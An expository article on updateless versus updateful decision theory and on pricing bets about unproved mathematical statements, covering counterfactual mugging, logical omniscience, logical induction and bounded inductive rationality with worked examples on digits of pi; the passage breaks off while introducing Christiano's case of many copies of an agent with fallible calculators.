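# Updateless decision theory and betting on unresolved logical questions

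## Two ways to choose a bet, and when they agree

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Its standard examples involve physical chance, like a coin toss, a die roll or tomorrow's weather. But an agent can also be unsure of a mathematical fact, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even. Mathematics alone determines the answer, and a short computer program can find it, but a person without the program has no more reason to guess "even" than "odd".

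A question like this one, whose answer follows from mathematics or computation alone, is a *logical question*. The probability that an agent gives to an answer it has not yet proved or computed is its *logical credence*. When that credence is one half for each of two answers, the question can serve as a coin toss and is called a *logical coin*. Suppose a bookmaker charges 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even. A buyer with credence one half expects to gain 0.5 × $0.60 − 0.5 × $0.40 = $0.10. This is the *expected utility* of buying, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and in the examples it equals dollars. The ticket is a *straight bet* because its payout depends only on the answer.

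So far the digit behaves just like a coin, but an agent that learns something before it bets can choose its bet in two ways. An *updateful* agent revises its credences on what it has learned and chooses the best act by the revised credences. An *updateless* agent uses its starting credences to choose the best *policy*, a rule that fixes an action for every observation it might make, and then takes the action that policy prescribes for the observation it actually made. For most bets the two procedures pick the same act, and a few lines of algebra explain why. An ordinary coin gives the clearest example of where they differ, since nobody disputes that a coin could have landed the other way.

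### What an act is worth: evidential and causal answers

Both procedures need an account of the expected utility of an act, and there are two standard ones. In *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that it is performed, counting whatever the act indicates about the rest of the world, including other agents. In *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes A for the act and U for utility. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the act is a. A CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to a and changed nothing that isn't downstream of the act.

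The two differ when something in the background influences both the act and the outcome. Sjölander's example is a genetic lesion that makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. Smokers then have more cancer than non-smokers even if smoking does no harm. That correlation affects E(U | A = a) but not E(U(a)). Sjölander also stresses that these expectations belong to the agent's own model of the world, which may differ from the truth. This matters for a digit of pi because the objective probability that the digit is even is either 0 or 1, so any credence in between can only be the agent's.

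A better-known case is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through a version in which the predictor is right only 75% of the time. The evidential expectation is then $750,000 for taking only the opaque box and $251,000 for taking both. A CDT agent still takes both, because the contents are already in place and the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

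The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about how to value an act. It doesn't involve updating, because the agent receives no news before it chooses. The updateful and updateless procedures differ over which credences to use when valuing an act. In principle, either view about how to value an act can be combined with either view about which credences to use. The evidential and causal views agree on a straight bet on pi, because buying a ticket neither causes nor indicates anything about the digit.

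### Where updateless decision theory came from

Wei Dai set out the updateless procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009, before the procedure was named *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with its own source code and a string of data holding all its memories and sensations. The world is a program that calls the algorithm at some point as it runs. To choose an output, the algorithm works out how the programs it cares about would run if it returned each possible output, then returns the output with the best expected result.

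That original version optimised only the output for the input actually received. Dai later found that this can go wrong, and LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. An experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that optimises only its present answer may settle on $10 if it expects its counterpart to say $10. An agent that compares whole policies chooses "$20 either way", because that earns $20, while "$10 either way" earns $10 and the two policies that vary with the coin earn nothing.

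McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the corrected version in one line. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the possible histories of the world-programs, U(E) is the utility of those histories, and M(f, E) is the probability that they would occur if the agent implemented f. The calculation uses no input at all. The agent finds the best mapping first, and only then looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input it has received. Nothing in the formula forbids a causal reading of M, though the LessWrong entry reports that Dai's own treatment of consequences is closer to EDT.

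The idea of choosing by policy predates 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and to a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, and note that Meacham proposed a similar procedure in 2010. Dai came to it from puzzles about copies and memory loss. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* opens with Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin, and cannot tell which waking she is in. Uncertainty about logical questions is also on the list, but the 2009 post did not solve it. Dai left M to be produced by a black box that he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and described maximising expected utility over its outputs as a placeholder. How to bet on a digit of pi has therefore been an open question in UDT from the start.

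### The agreement result

Let w range over a finite list of possible worlds, each a description of how things stand apart from what the agent does. Write P(w) for the agent's starting credence in w, and o(w) for the observation it makes there. Write u(w, a) for the utility that results if it does a in w. Now assume that each world contains exactly one decision by the agent, and that the payoff in a world depends on that decision and on nothing else the agent does or would do. The value of a policy p, by the starting credences, is then

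V(p) = Σ_w P(w) · u(w, p(o(w))).

Next, collect the worlds into groups according to the observation the agent makes in them:

V(p) = Σ_o [ Σ_{w : o(w) = o} P(w) · u(w, p(o)) ].

Each bracket contains only one entry of the policy, p(o), and no entry appears in two brackets. The agent can therefore choose its policy one observation at a time, and the total is maximized exactly when every bracket is.

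By Bayes' rule, an updateful agent who has just observed o has credence P(w)/P(o) in each world w where it would observe o, and zero in the others. Its expected utility for an act a is the bracket for o, with a in place of p(o), divided by P(o). Dividing every act's value by the same positive number does not change which act is best. So at each observation the best policy prescribes what the updateful agent would do, setting aside ties and observations with zero prior probability.

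The comparison assumes that the two agents agree about u and hold P(w) fixed while they weigh their options. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent and an EDT agent disagree about what taking one box leads to, and the algebra does not resolve this disagreement.

Soares and Fallenstein state without derivation that conditioning on one's observation is usually the best policy. They add that, judged by the starting credences, an updateless agent can do better than an updateful one but never worse. This is because whatever an updateful agent would do at each observation is itself a policy, so it is among those the updateless agent compares. The mugging below shows that the updateless agent can still do worse when judged by the updated credences.

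A small example illustrates the result. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. A witness, who reports the outcome correctly 80% of the time, says "heads". A bookmaker offers a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses L dollars on tails, and would have offered the same bet whatever the witness said.

The updateful agent raises its credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.8. It values the bet at 0.8 − 0.2L and accepts when L is below 4.

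The updateless agent does not change its credences when it sees the report. It considers four kinds of world: heads with a true report (credence 0.4), heads with a false report (0.1), tails with a true report (0.4) and tails with a false report (0.1). It has four policies to compare, because it can give either of two responses to each of the two possible reports.

| Policy | Value by the starting credences | Value when L = $2 |
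|---|---|---|
| Accept only if the witness says "heads" | 0.4 − 0.1L | $0.20 |
| Accept only if the witness says "tails" | 0.1 − 0.4L | −$0.70 |
| Always accept | 0.5 − 0.5L | −$0.50 |
| Never accept | 0 | $0 |

Accepting after "heads" adds 0.4 − 0.1L to the expected value of any policy, which is positive when L is below $4. The updateful agent has the same threshold, so the two agents agree. They also agree after "tails", when both accept only if L is below 25 cents.

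### Does an updateless agent ignore evidence?

An updateless agent's starting credences stay fixed, but its policy responds to the evidence, so its betting odds change with the witness's report. It chooses among all four rows of the table. The name "updateless" could be misread to mean that the agent must offer the same odds whatever it sees. That would rule out the top two rows and leave only "always" and "never". Such an agent would value the bet at 0.5 − 0.5L after any report and would turn it down at L = $2.

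Dai illustrated this point with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. Dai's algorithm looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls might be drawn. That function gives the standard statistical answer, the number of red balls remaining divided by the total number remaining. In Dai's sample run, the prediction starts at 0.5, falls to 0.444 after one red ball and 0.375 after two, and reaches zero once all five reds are gone. The total score is −7.98 for every order, because there are 252 equally likely colour sequences and the probabilities given to the colours drawn multiply to 1/252. An agent that always predicted 0.5 would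 score −10.

(Each world here holds ten decisions, where the proof allowed one. The scores simply add, though, and no prediction affects the score for another draw, so the grouping goes through draw by draw.)

Dai's procedure has no explicit updating step. When the algorithm receives an input, it can disregard any program that never calls it with that input and does not otherwise depend on its output. Setting those programs' probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest would not change its choice. The rescaling is the same division by P(o) that an updateful agent performs and an updateless agent can skip.

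### Where the agreement breaks

The proof used two assumptions, and each can fail. One fails when a world holds several deciders, such as many copies of one agent who all see the same thing and all bet, because the number of bets then differs from world to world. The other fails if the payoff in a world depends on what the agent would do at an observation it does not make there.

The simplest case in which the assumption about payoffs fails is *counterfactual mugging*, which Nesov (2009) introduced a few months before Dai's post. A perfectly honest predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

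By the credences the agent had before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent pays. An updateful agent knows that the coin landed tails, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and keeps its money.

The proof fails here because the payoff in the heads world depends on the policy's entry for "Omega asks me for $100", an observation that the agent makes only in the tails world. Collecting terms by policy entry therefore groups the terms from both worlds together. The updateful agent's calculation contains only the tails term, so the two sums are no longer proportional.

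Dai's post presents the same problem as a program, with heads and tails swapped and a starting balance of $100. Paying gives an expected balance of $5,050 and refusing gives $100, again a difference of $4,950. The program doesn't specify how accurate the predictor is, but the predictor doesn't need to be very accurate. If it predicts payment with probability q for an agent who would pay and r for one who would not, the advantage of paying is $5,000 × (q − r) − $50, which is positive when q exceeds r by more than one percentage point.

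Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons to pay. The agent could not have signed a contract in advance that fined it $1,000 for refusing, because it first heard of the game after the toss. Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect. In a postscript, Nesov also asks the reader to treat the coin as deterministic, so that there is no parallel branch of the universe in which another self collects the money. This makes the coin much like a digit of pi, except that a different value for the digit is logically impossible as well as unreal.

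The same structure can arise without a predictor. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is either High or Low and may reveal it. Suppose another player then states a probability p that the card is High, and Alice pays p² dollars. If she draws Low, she is tempted to show the card and pay nothing. But if she always does this, the other player can infer that a hidden card is High, so she pays $1 whenever she draws High, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, the other player can do no better than p = 0.5, and she pays 25 cents every time. Hiding a Low card costs her 25 cents in that game, but the policy of hiding it reduces what she would have paid if she had drawn High.

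### Whether the advance value settles anything

Everyone can agree on the figure of $4,950, but they dispute whether it gives someone who already knows that the coin landed tails a reason to pay.

One argument that it does starts from what agents would want for themselves. The LessWrong entry points out that CDT and EDT agents both refuse once Omega asks, although both would see the value of agreeing if they were offered the deal early enough. An EDT agent would need the offer before it learns how the coin fell. A CDT agent would need it before Omega makes the scan or copy of the agent on which the prediction is based, since later commitments cannot affect that copy. Such agents would pay to bind their later selves, or would rewrite their own decision procedure if they could. Their procedures lack *reflective consistency*, which a procedure has if an agent using it would not choose to replace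 it with a different one.

Soares and Fallenstein argue the same point with a blackmail case. An extortionist can release a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is running, a CDT agent pays, because $100 million is the smaller loss. An agent with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the extortionist never releases the virus against it.

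Some have tried to reach the same behaviour without giving up updating. An agent whom Omega asks for $100 might wonder whether it is the real agent, after tails, or the simulation that Omega runs after heads to make its prediction. If it gives each possibility credence one half, and cares about the real agent's money in both, then paying has an expected causal benefit of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is again $4,950. Cooper and colleagues examine this approach for Newcomb-like problems generally. They prove that it can recover the policy that is best in advance under certain conditions, including that the behaviour of the predictors and copies varies continuously with the agent's policy. When that dependence is discontinuous, there are cases in which no reasonable assignment of such credences recovers the best policy. The approach also doesn't help an agent who is sure that it is not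 a simulation.

The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, rejects the standard of success itself. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the contents before choosing. Taking both boxes is certain to bring $1,000 more than taking one, and Schwarz calls that the rational choice. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while most who take both leave with $1,000. But in his view, the worth of a pattern of behaviour does not settle whether a particular choice is rational. By this reasoning, an agent facing the mugging can accept every step of the calculation in advance, regret not being the kind of agent that pays, and still be right to refuse.

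A symmetric version of the mugging narrows this disagreement. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays in both cases is certain to end up with $9,900. An updateful agent reasons in either case that paying now cannot change the reward, so it refuses and is certain to end up with nothing. We can see which agent does better without averaging over an outcome known not to have happened. This answers the complaint that the $4,950 is an average over a coin toss that has already been settled, but it does not answer Schwarz, who never denied that irrational agents may end up richer.

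The updateless agent has a difficulty of its own, which a commenter raised under Nesov's post. A second predictor, No-mega, might give $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If the agent's starting credence is c that it will meet No-mega and 1 − c that it will meet Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − c) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × c. Paying is better only if c is below about 0.33. An updateful agent standing in front of Omega could ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent has to consider both predictors because its policy toward Omega also determines whether No-mega would give it money. Whether it should pay Omega therefore depends on how likely it thought it was to meet No-mega before it met either of them.

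## What a credence in an unproved statement is, and how to price a bet on it

A bettor who gives credence one half to "the millionth digit of pi is even" treats the digit like a coin toss. Standard probability theory does not allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives three axioms: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. So a statement is never more probable than anything it entails. If A entails B, B can be true with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A).

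The axioms of arithmetic, with a definition of pi, entail the value of every digit of pi. An agent that is certain of these axioms, and whose credences obey the axioms of probability, must therefore be certain of every digit, including those that nobody has computed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the 87,653rd digit. If that digit is a 7, the agent must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*.

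The difficulty also appears in probability theory, which represents an unknown quantity as a function with a value in each possible state of the world. A die roll has different values in different states, so an agent can spread its credence over them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, point out that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2 in every state. The agent therefore has no other values to spread its credence over, and if it expects any value other than 2, it is *incoherent*, meaning that its credences leave it open to a Dutch book.

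### How an even-odds bet becomes a sure loss

Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) sets out the Dutch book argument for this conclusion. The argument starts from the rule that an agent with credence p in a statement should pay any amount below p × S for a ticket that pays S if the statement is true. For example, an agent with credence one half in "even" should pay 49 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if "even" is true.

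Suppose the digit is odd. Then it is odd in every logically possible world, and an agent that buys a 49-cent ticket on "even" loses 49 cents in all of them. If the digit is even, the same is true of a 49-cent ticket on "odd". The agent is willing to buy either ticket, so whatever the digit is, it is willing to buy one that cannot win.

A parallel argument uses accuracy instead of money. A credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A credence of one half scores 0.25 whatever the answer, while a credence of 1 in the true answer scores 0 in every logically possible world. According to this argument, the credence of one half is irrational because the alternative is more accurate in all those worlds.

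However, the bookmaker in this Dutch book must know the digit to choose which ticket to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks. By contrast, if an agent gives credence 0.6 to "even" and 0.6 to "odd", a bookmaker who doesn't know the digit can sell it both tickets at 59 cents each, collect $1.18 and pay out $1. That agent could find its mistake by itself, whereas an agent with credence one half in each answer has merely failed to do a long computation.

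The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that the theory of personal probability requires someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

### Worlds that an agent has not ruled out

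The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year. As Pettigrew reconstructs the reply, the Dutch book argument and the accuracy argument both depend on a choice of worlds. In both, an option is irrational if another option does better at every world in a chosen set, and logical omniscience is required only if every world in that set is logically possible. Hacking instead used the set of worlds that are *personally possible* for the agent, meaning those it has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means.

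An agent that has not computed the millionth digit considers two worlds possible, one where the digit is even and one where it is odd. One of them is in fact impossible, but the agent can't tell which. A 49-cent ticket on "even" wins in the first world, so the agent does not see the ticket as a sure loss.

Pettigrew shows how constraints on credences appear as an agent reasons. Take three sentences A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". An agent that has not noticed the connection has eight personally possible worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and any credences are permissible. Once it sees that C is "A or B", four worlds remain, and its credence in C must be at least as high as each of its credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. If it then learns that A and B are incompatible, three worlds remain, and its credence in C must equal that sum.

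An agent that understands "even" and "odd" knows that exactly one of them is true of the digit, so its two credences must add up to 1. This rules out 0.6 for each, but allows 0.5 for each, or 0.9 and 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals like Hacking's, which relax the old requirement until the agent finds a proof, don't settle what credence the agent should have in the meantime.

One objection to Pettigrew's account is that it still demands too much. A statement might be true in all of an agent's personally possible worlds without the agent noticing, and the account would still require the agent to be certain of it. Pettigrew replies that an agent cannot rule out every world where a statement is false without realising it. Someone may have proved p, and separately proved that p implies q, without putting the two together. A world in which both proofs are correct and q is false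 may then remain personally possible for them, even though it is logically impossible.

Another objection is that an agent could avoid criticism on this account by never reasoning, since it would then never rule anything out. Pettigrew answers that an agent is open to criticism when the expected improvement in its decisions from reasoning outweighs the time and effort involved. A logic teacher who is unsure of an elementary law has no excuse, but a student meeting it for the first time may have one. An agent that could reason instantly and without effort would have no excuse for any ignorance of logic, so Pettigrew keeps logical omniscience as a requirement for ideal agents.

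### Weaker logic, or degrees of incoherence

Other philosophers tried to weaken the probability axioms by a fixed amount, instead of letting each agent's reasoning set the limits. In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed that a Bayesian agent need only be certain of truths that follow from the meanings of words like "and", "or" and "not". The agent treats more complicated claims as single sentences with no internal structure, so it can be unsure of them.

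Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had long known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that his theory of gravity implied it. They learned nothing new about Mercury, only the logical fact that the theory entails the anomaly. Suppose an astronomer is certain of the anomaly and has credence 0.3 that the theory is true and entails it, 0.2 that the theory is true and does not entail it, 0.1 that the theory is false but entails it, and 0.4 that neither holds. The astronomer's credence in the theory is then 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. On learning of the entailment, it rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. An agent that had to be certain of every entailment from the start could not make this update.

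In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed restricting the rules of inference, so that two logically equivalent statements can have different probabilities until the agent has connected them. Under either proposal, "the millionth digit is even" can have credence one half.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that real ignorance doesn't follow such boundaries. A person may miss an easy consequence in Garber's simple logic and know a hard theorem outside it. They add that none of these proposals includes a decision theory, and they ask how coherent prices would still differ from incoherent ones if each agent decides which worlds count. Pettigrew's later account provides an answer to the last question, because prices of 0.6 on both "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" remain incoherent for anyone who knows that a digit can't be both.

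They propose admitting that doubt about mathematics is incoherent and measuring how incoherent it is. They divide the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by a measure of the size of the bets, and the result depends on which measure they use. For example, an agent with credences of 0.6 in both "even" and "odd" will, at its own prices, spend $1.20 on two tickets that together return $1. Dividing the guaranteed loss of 20 cents by the $1.20 at risk gives a rate of one sixth.

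That method doesn't distinguish between credences when an agent buys a single ticket on a false statement. An agent with credence 0.5 pays 50 cents, an agent with credence 0.01 pays one cent, and both lose everything they paid, so both would have a rate of 1. For such cases, Seidenfeld and colleagues divide the loss by the ticket's prize instead. The degree of incoherence is then the distance between the credence and the statement's truth value of 0, so it is 0.5 for the first agent and 0.01 for the second.

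They also show that an incoherent agent can learn. Imagine points falling at random inside a circle that has a square inscribed in it. The square covers 2/π of the circle's area, so the proportion of points that land in it is evidence about pi. An agent starts with its credence spread evenly over all possible values of the square's share of the area. This is incoherent, because 2/π is a constant and the only coherent credence in its true value is 1. The agent then applies Bayes' rule as usual after each point. In their example, the proportion after 10^16 points is 0.63661977236, and the agent is more than 99.9% sure that the square's share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990, which implies that the sixth decimal of pi is 2. As the number of points grows, the degree of incoherence almost surely goes to zero.

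This is a reason to keep using Bayes' rule, but it doesn't give a price for a bet on a digit that the agent has no time to investigate. The agent can't calculate its degree of incoherence without knowing the answer. It could try to minimize its worst-case incoherence, which gives a credence of one half for "even". But the same rule, applied separately to "the digit is a 7", also gives one half, and 50 cents is far too much for a ticket that seems to win one time in ten. The agent has to use what it knows about other digits to arrive at 10 cents.

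### Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit forever

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this use of patterns central to their theory. Their reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process proves theorems one by one. The reasoner should do better than wait for the proofs.

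They state their standard for such a reasoner in terms of a market.

1. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the share's price. If the probability is 50% on a given day, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day.
2. Traders buy and sell at these prices. The only traders that count are those whose strategies a computer can generate in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A trader that needs an astronomically long computation to find its next trade does not count.
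3. A trader may risk only a limited amount. It cannot go ever deeper into debt while waiting for a win.
4. A trader exploits the market if it keeps within that limit and its profits grow without bound.

The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets this criterion a *logical inductor*.

The criterion pushes prices toward sensible values. Suppose a reasoner charged 30 cents for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at every large n. A simple trader could sell one share for each digit. If sevens make up a tenth of later digits, as they appear to, the trader would collect 30 cents a share and pay out 10 cents on average. It could limit its risk by keeping its sales small until earlier bets are settled, and its profit would still grow without limit. The reasoner therefore cannot keep charging 30 cents.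 It cannot keep charging 3 cents either, because another trader could profit by buying. If no efficient method predicts later digits better than chance, the price settles near 10 cents.

The trader in this example exploits a lasting pattern in the prices, so it doesn't need to know any particular digit. A bookmaker that happens to know the millionth digit can still win 49 cents from a logical inductor, and the criterion allows this because it is a single profit of a fixed size. Garrabrant and colleagues have thus weakened the Dutch book standard by removing its requirement of omniscience.

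"Logical Induction" proves that a computable algorithm can meet the logical induction criterion. For any one trader, the algorithm can find prices at which that trader makes no trades. Each day it combines more traders into a "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades, so none of the traders combined this way can exploit the market.

A logical inductor has several properties that philosophers had asked for separately. Its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, it learns statistical patterns in statements it cannot yet prove, and it becomes well calibrated, so that about 30% of the statements it assigns a probability of 30% turn out to be true. It also comes to treat its future probabilities as more accurate than its present ones. These properties all follow from the logical induction criterion alone, which is good evidence that the criterion captures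 something about reasoning well under logical uncertainty.

But these guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the proven bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. They also say that the algorithm is impractical and does not choose which questions to work on. For one bet today, the criterion permits almost any price. A reasoner could charge 95 cents this morning for a bet that the millionth digit is even and correct the price by evening. A trader could profit from the mistake, but only once and only by a limited amount.

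### An agent that tests promises

A logical inductor produces probabilities, which a bettor still has to turn into choices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, work with choices directly and assign no probabilities to mathematical statements. Their agent faces a series of decisions. For each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will receive, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

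Oesterheld and colleagues open with a choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the only advice is to compute the digit and choose the payment based on it if it is 1. If nobody can feasibly do better than guess, it seems clear that the agent should take the 0.6, and they wanted a theory that explains why.

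In their theory, the agent considers a collection of *hypotheses*. Each hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and assigns it a number, called the hypothesis's *promise* of reward. The agent must meet two conditions.

The agent must not overestimate its rewards. Over many rounds, its average estimate minus the average reward it receives must not be above zero in the limit.

The agent must also test any hypothesis that, in infinitely many rounds, promises more than the agent's own estimate. In a test, the agent takes the option the hypothesis recommends and compares the reward with the promise. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

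A hypothesis that recommends betting on digits of pi and promises 0.9 each time will fail this test. If the bets pay 0.5 on average, it falls short by about 0.4 per test, or about 40 after a hundred tests. The agent may then ignore the hypothesis's promises, though it must still test the hypothesis from time to time.

### Repeated bets on the digits of pi

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the two conditions to a series of bets. In round t, the agent chooses between a payoff equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and a guaranteed payment x, which may change from round to round. The digit's position doubles each round, so an agent whose computing time grows slowly soon can't compute the digits. They say nobody knows whether the nth digit of pi can be guessed better than at random in fewer than about n steps. They assume that the agent lacks the computing power to predict the digits.

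One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least x. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must be at least the average of x. An agent that always took the certain payment would also meet this requirement.

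Now add a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits, the tests pay 0.5 on average, which is 0.01 more than promised, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis forever. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the agent's estimate must be at least x and at least one half.

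Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn what it estimates. Suppose the certain payment alternates between 0.40 and 0.60. Always taking the digit earns 0.50 on average, and so does always taking the certain payment. But the agent's estimates must be at least 0.50 when the certain payment is 0.40 and at least 0.60 when it is 0.60, so they average at least 0.55. Without predicting digits, the agent can earn that much only if it takes the digit when the certain payment is 0.40 and the certain payment when it is 0.60, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent therefore ends up betting as if it had credence one half in each digit.

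Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder, subtracts the promised amount from that hypothesis's budget, and adds the reward it receives. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, though small regular allowances let it bid again later. The agent uses slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this extra time is necessary.

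As with logical induction, the result applies to a long series of bets, not to any particular one. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a rational agent need not bet at even odds on binary digits from the outset, but only has to learn to do so. They also say that no theory could in practice give us the odds to offer a colleague on an unproved conjecture, such as Goldbach's claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

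### One ticket and no time to compute

Suppose an agent has one chance to buy a $1 ticket on "the millionth digit of pi is even". It has no evidence about that particular digit and must decide before it can compute anything.

Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality do not determine this agent's price, but they suggest how to find one. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that a good reasoner's credence in an unproved statement should match how often similar statements are true. Five of the ten possible digits are even, and even and odd digits appear about equally often in the known digits of pi. If the agent knows nothing that distinguishes the millionth digit from the others, its natural credence that the digit is even is one half. This credence still depends on a judgment about which statements count as similar, and another agent might judge differently.

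Once the agent has a credence p, the price follows. Buying at price k gains 1 − k if the digit is even and loses k if it is odd, so the expected gain is

p × (1 − k) − (1 − p) × k = p − k.

The agent should buy at any price below p dollars. If p is one half, it should turn down a ticket at 55 cents, because buying it would lose the agent an expected 5 cents.

Updating makes no difference to this calculation. The agent considers two worlds, one where the digit is even and one where it is odd, and sees the same offer in both. An updateful agent has learned nothing that would change its credence, so it values the purchase at p − k. An updateless agent compares the policies "buy when offered" and "refuse when offered" using its starting credence and gets the same figure. The algebra showing that the two agents agree still applies even though one of the worlds is mathematically impossible, because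 it uses only the agent's credence in each world and the bet's payoff there. With a starting credence of 0.7, either agent would pay up to 70 cents.

The condition that there be no relevant evidence also excludes evidence from the bookmaker's choice of bets. Suppose the agent knows that the bookmaker has computed the digit and sells only losing tickets, each for 40 cents. An offer of a ticket on "even" then reveals that the digit is odd. The updateful agent's credence in "even" drops to zero, so it refuses. The updateless agent also refuses, because it sees that buying whatever ticket the bookmaker offers loses 40 cents whether the digit is even or odd. Either agent can start with a credence of one half and still avoid the sure loss if it accounts for what the bookmaker knows.

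## A bet on an unreliable calculator's answer

If an agent has one ticket to buy and no time to compute, it bets at its starting credence, whether it is updateful or updateless. If the agent also has a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes, and many copies of the agent are in the same position, one kind of agent can be willing to risk a loss 99 times as large as the other kind will, even though the bet still pays according to the answer alone.

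The case comes from the computer scientist Paul Christiano. Let X be a mathematical statement that the agent can't settle in its head, such as the claim that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. The agent's starting credence in X is one half. It has a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator's answer is that X is true. A bookmaker offers a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses L dollars if X is false.

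For an agent without copies, this bet has the same structure as the earlier example of the witness to a coin toss, but with different numbers. Bayes' rule raises the agent's credence in X from 0.5 to 0.99, so the bet is worth 0.99 − 0.01L. The agent should accept when L is below 99, and an updateless agent has the same threshold.

### Adding the copies

Christiano then supposes that the universe is large enough to contain N copies of the agent, where N is very large. Each copy has its own calculator, and each copy whose calculator shows "true" gets the same offer. The agent wants the largest total winnings across all copies and doesn't care which copies win.

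Because X is a mathematical statement, it has the same truth value for every copy. The calculators fail independently, so the proportion of copies that see each reading is nearly fixed.

| | Copies who see "true" | Copies who see "false" |
|---|---|---|
| X is true | 0.99N | 0.01N |
| X is false | 0.01N | 0.99N |

Whether X is true or false, some copies see "true" and others see "false", so seeing "true" doesn't rule out either answer. A copy that sees "true" learns only that it is one of the copies that did, and there are many more of these if X is true.

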